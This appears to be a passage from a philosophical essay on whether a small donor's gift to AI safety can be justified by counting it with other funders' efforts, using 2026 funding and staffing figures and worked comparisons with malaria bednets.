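Act consequentialists can accept very little of this, because they judge each act by its own results. On their view, two gifts with the same results are equally good, even if only one belongs to an impressive set. Parfit meant his principle about sets for consequentialists too, but philosophers dispute whether they should accept it. They also cannot accept Nefsky's reason if an act can help without making a difference to what happens. Hindriks says his account is incompatible with their view because they would require any contribution whose expected benefits exceed its costs, however slightly it raised the chance of success.

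An act consequentialist could count unfairness as a bad result, but she would then have to weigh the annoyance of a few donors against 1.2 lives. She can accept the advice to mobilise other people or organise a pledge, because those acts have results too. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she may also treat her gift as evidence of what others will do. Otherwise, other people's gifts matter to her only because they affect what her $5,000 will achieve.

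## Whose efforts count as the joint effort

So far the donor has not specified whose money makes up the billion dollars in her arithmetic. If she wants to count other people's contributions along with her own, she has to say whose. Her answer can change the verdict, because a few thousand small donors do far less for each living person than everyone who has ever paid for AI safety.

### Who pays and who does the work

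The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grant platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The list, updated on 1 November, excludes governments and the AI companies' own safety budgets. Manifund warns that some money is counted twice, because funders give through one another, and that many of the numbers are best guesses. It estimates $250 million for 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

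Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder on the list. It gave $409 million in 2025, 72 per cent of the total, and expects to give a billion dollars in 2026, 54 per cent of that year's expected total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main 2026 round. Five funders account for 89 per cent of the money expected for 2026.

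Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers a narrower category of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Counts of staff are rougher. An informal count in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. It missed many people who work on the subject elsewhere.

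In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) found roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. "Safety staff" has no agreed definition. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, where the 2025 count had found 15 technical safety researchers.

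### Six candidate groups

The table applies the donor's working assumption, a cut of one in 10,000 for each billion dollars, to pools of different sizes.

| Whose money counts | Amount | Cut in each person's risk | Against the average net recipient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's | $5,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 1.6 million times weaker |
| Small donors, 2026 | $12 million | 1.2 in a million | 680 times weaker |
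| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 8 times weaker |
| All thirteen funders, 2026 | $1.85 billion | 1.9 in 10,000 | 4.4 times weaker |
| All recorded giving since 2007 | $3.5 billion | 3.5 in 10,000 | 2.3 times weaker |
| The same, plus ten more years at the 2026 rate | $22 billion | 22 in 10,000 | 2.7 times stronger |

*Small donors.* Coefficient Giving looks for donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and the private funds of Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, are open to those who give more than $100,000. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund take gifts from the public and expect to give away about $12 million between them in 2026. That figure probably overstates what small donors give, since larger funders also give through Manifund, though it leaves out small gifts made directly to research groups. Small donors mostly share an aim, and on Manifund they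 can see each other's gifts, but nobody decides for all of them. Their pooled chance of making a difference is just above a threshold of one in a million, but far below it at Kosonen's more cautious rate.

The group of *all philanthropic funders* is about 150 times as large. On the table's assumption, this group would have fallen short of Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 in 2025 but will pass it in 2026. So a donor who accepts that threshold should have turned AI safety down in 2025 but may give in 2026.

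The funders' aims also overlap only in part. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people, and Schmidt Sciences funds safety research but spends more of its AI money on other things, including speeding up AI progress. Coefficient Giving belongs to both of the efforts the donor is choosing between. By default, it gives the Against Malaria Foundation its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, and in August 2026 it made its largest grant ever to that charity. So if the group is defined by its funders rather than by the purpose of their gifts, its joint effort includes buying malaria nets.

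*Funders and researchers together.* Adding the researchers whom the funders pay does not increase the pooled effect, because the assumed cut in risk already comes from their work. Counting the money and the work separately would count that cut twice. But funders and the researchers they pay can act together more easily than most donors can, since they agree in the grant what each side will do, though some researchers may care only about the salary or the publications.

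AI companies pay their own safety staff, so the $1.85 billion doesn't include that work. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost a million dollars a year in pay and computing, which is a guess, including them would enlarge the pool by a fifth. Many of them presumably want what the donor wants. But they work for four rival companies, and a safety team can do little that its employer doesn't allow.

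One option is to count everyone whose choices affect the risk, including the people who build AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2026) found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010. This group as a whole raises the risk, because advanced AI could not cause a catastrophe if nobody built it. The group could also remove the risk by stopping. If the risk is 5 per cent, stopping would do about 61 times as much for each person as a bednet does for its average recipient. But we can't judge the donor's gift from either the danger the group creates or the good it could do by stopping.

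The group has no common aim and could act together only through agreements between competitors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting one kind of agreement, in which AI companies would inspect each other's security.

*Past and future contributors.* Manifund's database Trace has recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, with grants going back to 2007, though Manifund notes that the figures for funders who don't report their donations are guesses. Ten more years at the 2026 rate would bring the pool to $22 billion, and each person would have a stronger claim to it than the average net recipient has to one net. But someone who counts ten years of AI safety gifts should also count repeated gifts of nets. A child who slept under nets until she was five would gain 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, five to eleven times what the $22 billion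 buys each person.

It is also hard to see how the donor could act together with people who gave in 2007 and can't change what they did, or with people who haven't yet decided anything. But Kosonen points out that if each generation counts only its own chance of stopping a slow disaster, every generation might find that chance too small and do nothing.

### Beside a much larger funder

Coefficient Giving's billion dollars is 200,000 times the donor's $5,000, and it doesn't depend on her. In an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the compiler remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. They will presumably stay in it whatever she does. Together, she and Coefficient Giving cut each person's risk by

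1/10,000 + 1/2,000,000,000,

and she supplies only the second term. If belonging to this group justified her gift, it would also justify a gift of one cent.

Kosonen's asteroid case doesn't support putting a small donor and Coefficient Giving in one group. If all the operators dismiss their own tiny chances, the asteroid hits. If all small donors dismissed theirs, AI safety would lose about $12 million out of $1.85 billion, or less than 1 per cent, and the large funders would carry on. Coefficient Giving doesn't need to pool with anyone, because its own chance of one in 10,000 is a hundred times a threshold of one in a million. Only the small donors could defeat themselves as a group by ignoring small chances, and they can achieve only a modest amount together.

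This has an odd consequence. Suppose the billion dollars came from 200,000 people who gave $5,000 each. The whole effort would disappear if they all kept their money, so each of them could appeal to pooling. Yet the donor's gift would do exactly as much for each living person as it does now. Whether she has a reason to give would then depend on whether the rest of the money came from many people or from one couple. A defender of pooling can accept this by arguing that the effort depends on people like her in the first case but not in the second. But then the pool she may appeal to is closer to $12 million than to a billion.

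A small gift can still matter beside a large one. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how $143,000 from four people in 2023 started the research group Timaeus, which later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. If the early money caused the later grant, each early dollar led to more than 1,000 later ones. But Manifund chose the example because it turned out well, and Coefficient Giving might otherwise have spent the $160 million on other safety work.

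Small donors might also pay for things that large funders overlook. The founders of a public funding platform say in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that big funders can't serve projects that need $5,000 to $50,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications to the platform's first round, which spent its million dollars on 33 projects. Since then, large funders have begun to reach this range indirectly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, has made 1,181 "rapid" grants that average just under $3,000. Still, a donor who finds a good project that nobody else would fund can point to what her own money does, without appealing to a group's effort.

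### Four ways to draw the line

She might count everyone who shares her intention. Kosonen quotes the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that a group acts jointly if its members intend to contribute to a collective end. Suppose half of the asteroid operators want to save the Earth and the other half fire only because they get paid for each shot. All the shots are equally likely to hit, but under this rule the first half can't count the second half's, so they may decide that their own chance of success is too small to act on.

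If shared intentions define the joint effort, it can also include people who are working against each other. One donor pays for a campaign to stop the AI companies, and another pays for research that helps those companies continue safely. Both intend to prevent a catastrophe, and each may think the other makes one more likely.

Defining the joint effort by a common plan would treat similar gifts differently, though it seems a firmer basis. The new fund Lightcone Commons, for example, combines several donors' money into one round of grants. If joining a plan is what counts, someone who gives $5,000 to a research group through a pooled fund can cite the whole fund's effort as a reason for her gift, while her neighbour, who gives the same sum directly to the same group, cannot. It would be strange if the paperwork made that difference.

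Perhaps the group should include only people whose choices depend on one another. Jaan Tallinn, whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant programme, offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other funders gave $10 million too. According to the launch figures, Moskovitz was to give about $5 million and six others a little over $9 million in total. Without Moskovitz, the condition would probably have failed, but it would still have been met if any one of the other six, including the one who gave $100,000, had withdrawn. This criterion would therefore exclude the small contributors.

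The criterion also includes some groups that nobody would want to join. If each AI company works faster because its rivals do, the companies' choices depend closely on each other, and together they create more danger. It excludes asteroid operators who have to fire at the same moment without communicating, although they are the people that pooling efforts was supposed to help.

Evidential decision theorists would count other people's efforts in proportion to how much those people reason like the donor. Kosonen notes that this would settle whether to count small children, animals, aliens or AI systems, which other views leave open. But if one person supports a project after a long calculation and another supports it because of a horoscope, neither choice is much evidence of the other. Neither donor may then count the other's gift, even though both gifts help the project in the same way.

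The size of the field is also a problem for this approach. To reach a threshold of one in a million, the donor's choice would have to be evidence of 20,000 gifts of $5,000, but small donors' $12 million amounts to only 2,400. She can hardly count Tuna and Moskovitz's giving to make up the difference, because they are unlikely to reason as she does about whether $5,000 is too little to matter.

People who agree on whose efforts to count may still disagree about what those efforts achieve. With Buffon's threshold, a member who puts the risk from AI at 5 per cent may count the joint effort, while one who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent may ignore it. Kosonen leaves open what they should do in that case.

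### Work that has no effect or does harm

All of these figures assume that money labelled "AI safety" lowers the risk. Some of it surely doesn't, and some may raise it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against supporting companies racing to build more capable systems, and objects that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as safety work. In 2026 the managers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disagreed over whether those grants would do more good or harm.

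A little harmful work can cancel a lot of useful work. Suppose that 60 per cent of the $1.85 billion lowers the risk at the assumed rate, 25 per cent has no effect, and 15 per cent raises the risk at the same rate. The pooled cut is then

(0.60 − 0.15) × 1.85 ≈ 0.83 in 10,000,

less than half of what the table shows. If each harmful dollar does four times as much as a useful one, the pooled effect is zero. These percentages are invented, but nobody has better ones.

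Judging efforts as a group can let a harmful gift pass, just as it can a useless project. A donation that raises everyone's risk by one in two billion still belongs to a group that, on the first set of percentages, lowers that risk by 0.83 in 10,000.

A defender of pooling could require every member's contribution to help rather than harm, and use the group only to decide whether the help is large enough to count. This is a sensible repair, but the donor would then have to know whether her own gift helps or harms, which may be harder to judge than whether the field as a whole does more good than harm.

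### Marking off a single act

If someone who judges only single gifts objects that this shows how arbitrary pooling is, the defender can reply that single gifts need boundaries too. The donor who pays in instalments has to decide whether she is making one gift or twelve, and large funders have the same problem. Coefficient Giving's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. On the table's assumption, an average grant has about a one in 5.7 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A funder that ignored chances below one in a million and judged its grants one at a time would therefore ignore almost all of them, even though the whole year's grants together have a chance about 40 times that threshold.

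Monton and Smith would tell the funder to consider its grants together, but Kosonen notes that they assume rational people can commit themselves to future choices. Many people can't. Someone who resolves to give $5,000 every year may lose interest after two years, while strangers who sign a binding pledge may all pay. So the ability to commit doesn't distinguish one person's choices from a group's.

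Even someone making a single choice has to decide how to divide up what might happen. In another of Kosonen's examples, humanity will last a billion years unless one of two space programmes succeeds. Programme 1 has a 3 per cent chance of extending that to two billion years and a 2 per cent chance of extending it to five billion. The chances for Programme 2 are 4 per cent and 1 per cent. The two programmes have the same result in every case except one, where Programme 1 gives humanity five billion years and Programme 2 gives it two billion.

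Programme 1 is therefore clearly better. But someone whose threshold is just above 2 per cent, and who sorts the cases by how long humanity lasts, ignores the chance of five billion years under both programmes. She then compares a 3 per cent chance of two billion years under Programme 1 with a 4 per cent chance under Programme 2, and chooses Programme 2.

These examples show that a person can't reject pooling merely because the edges of a group are unclear. Still, the donor's own gifts are limited by her money and her lifespan, while no similar limit determines where a group of contributors ends.
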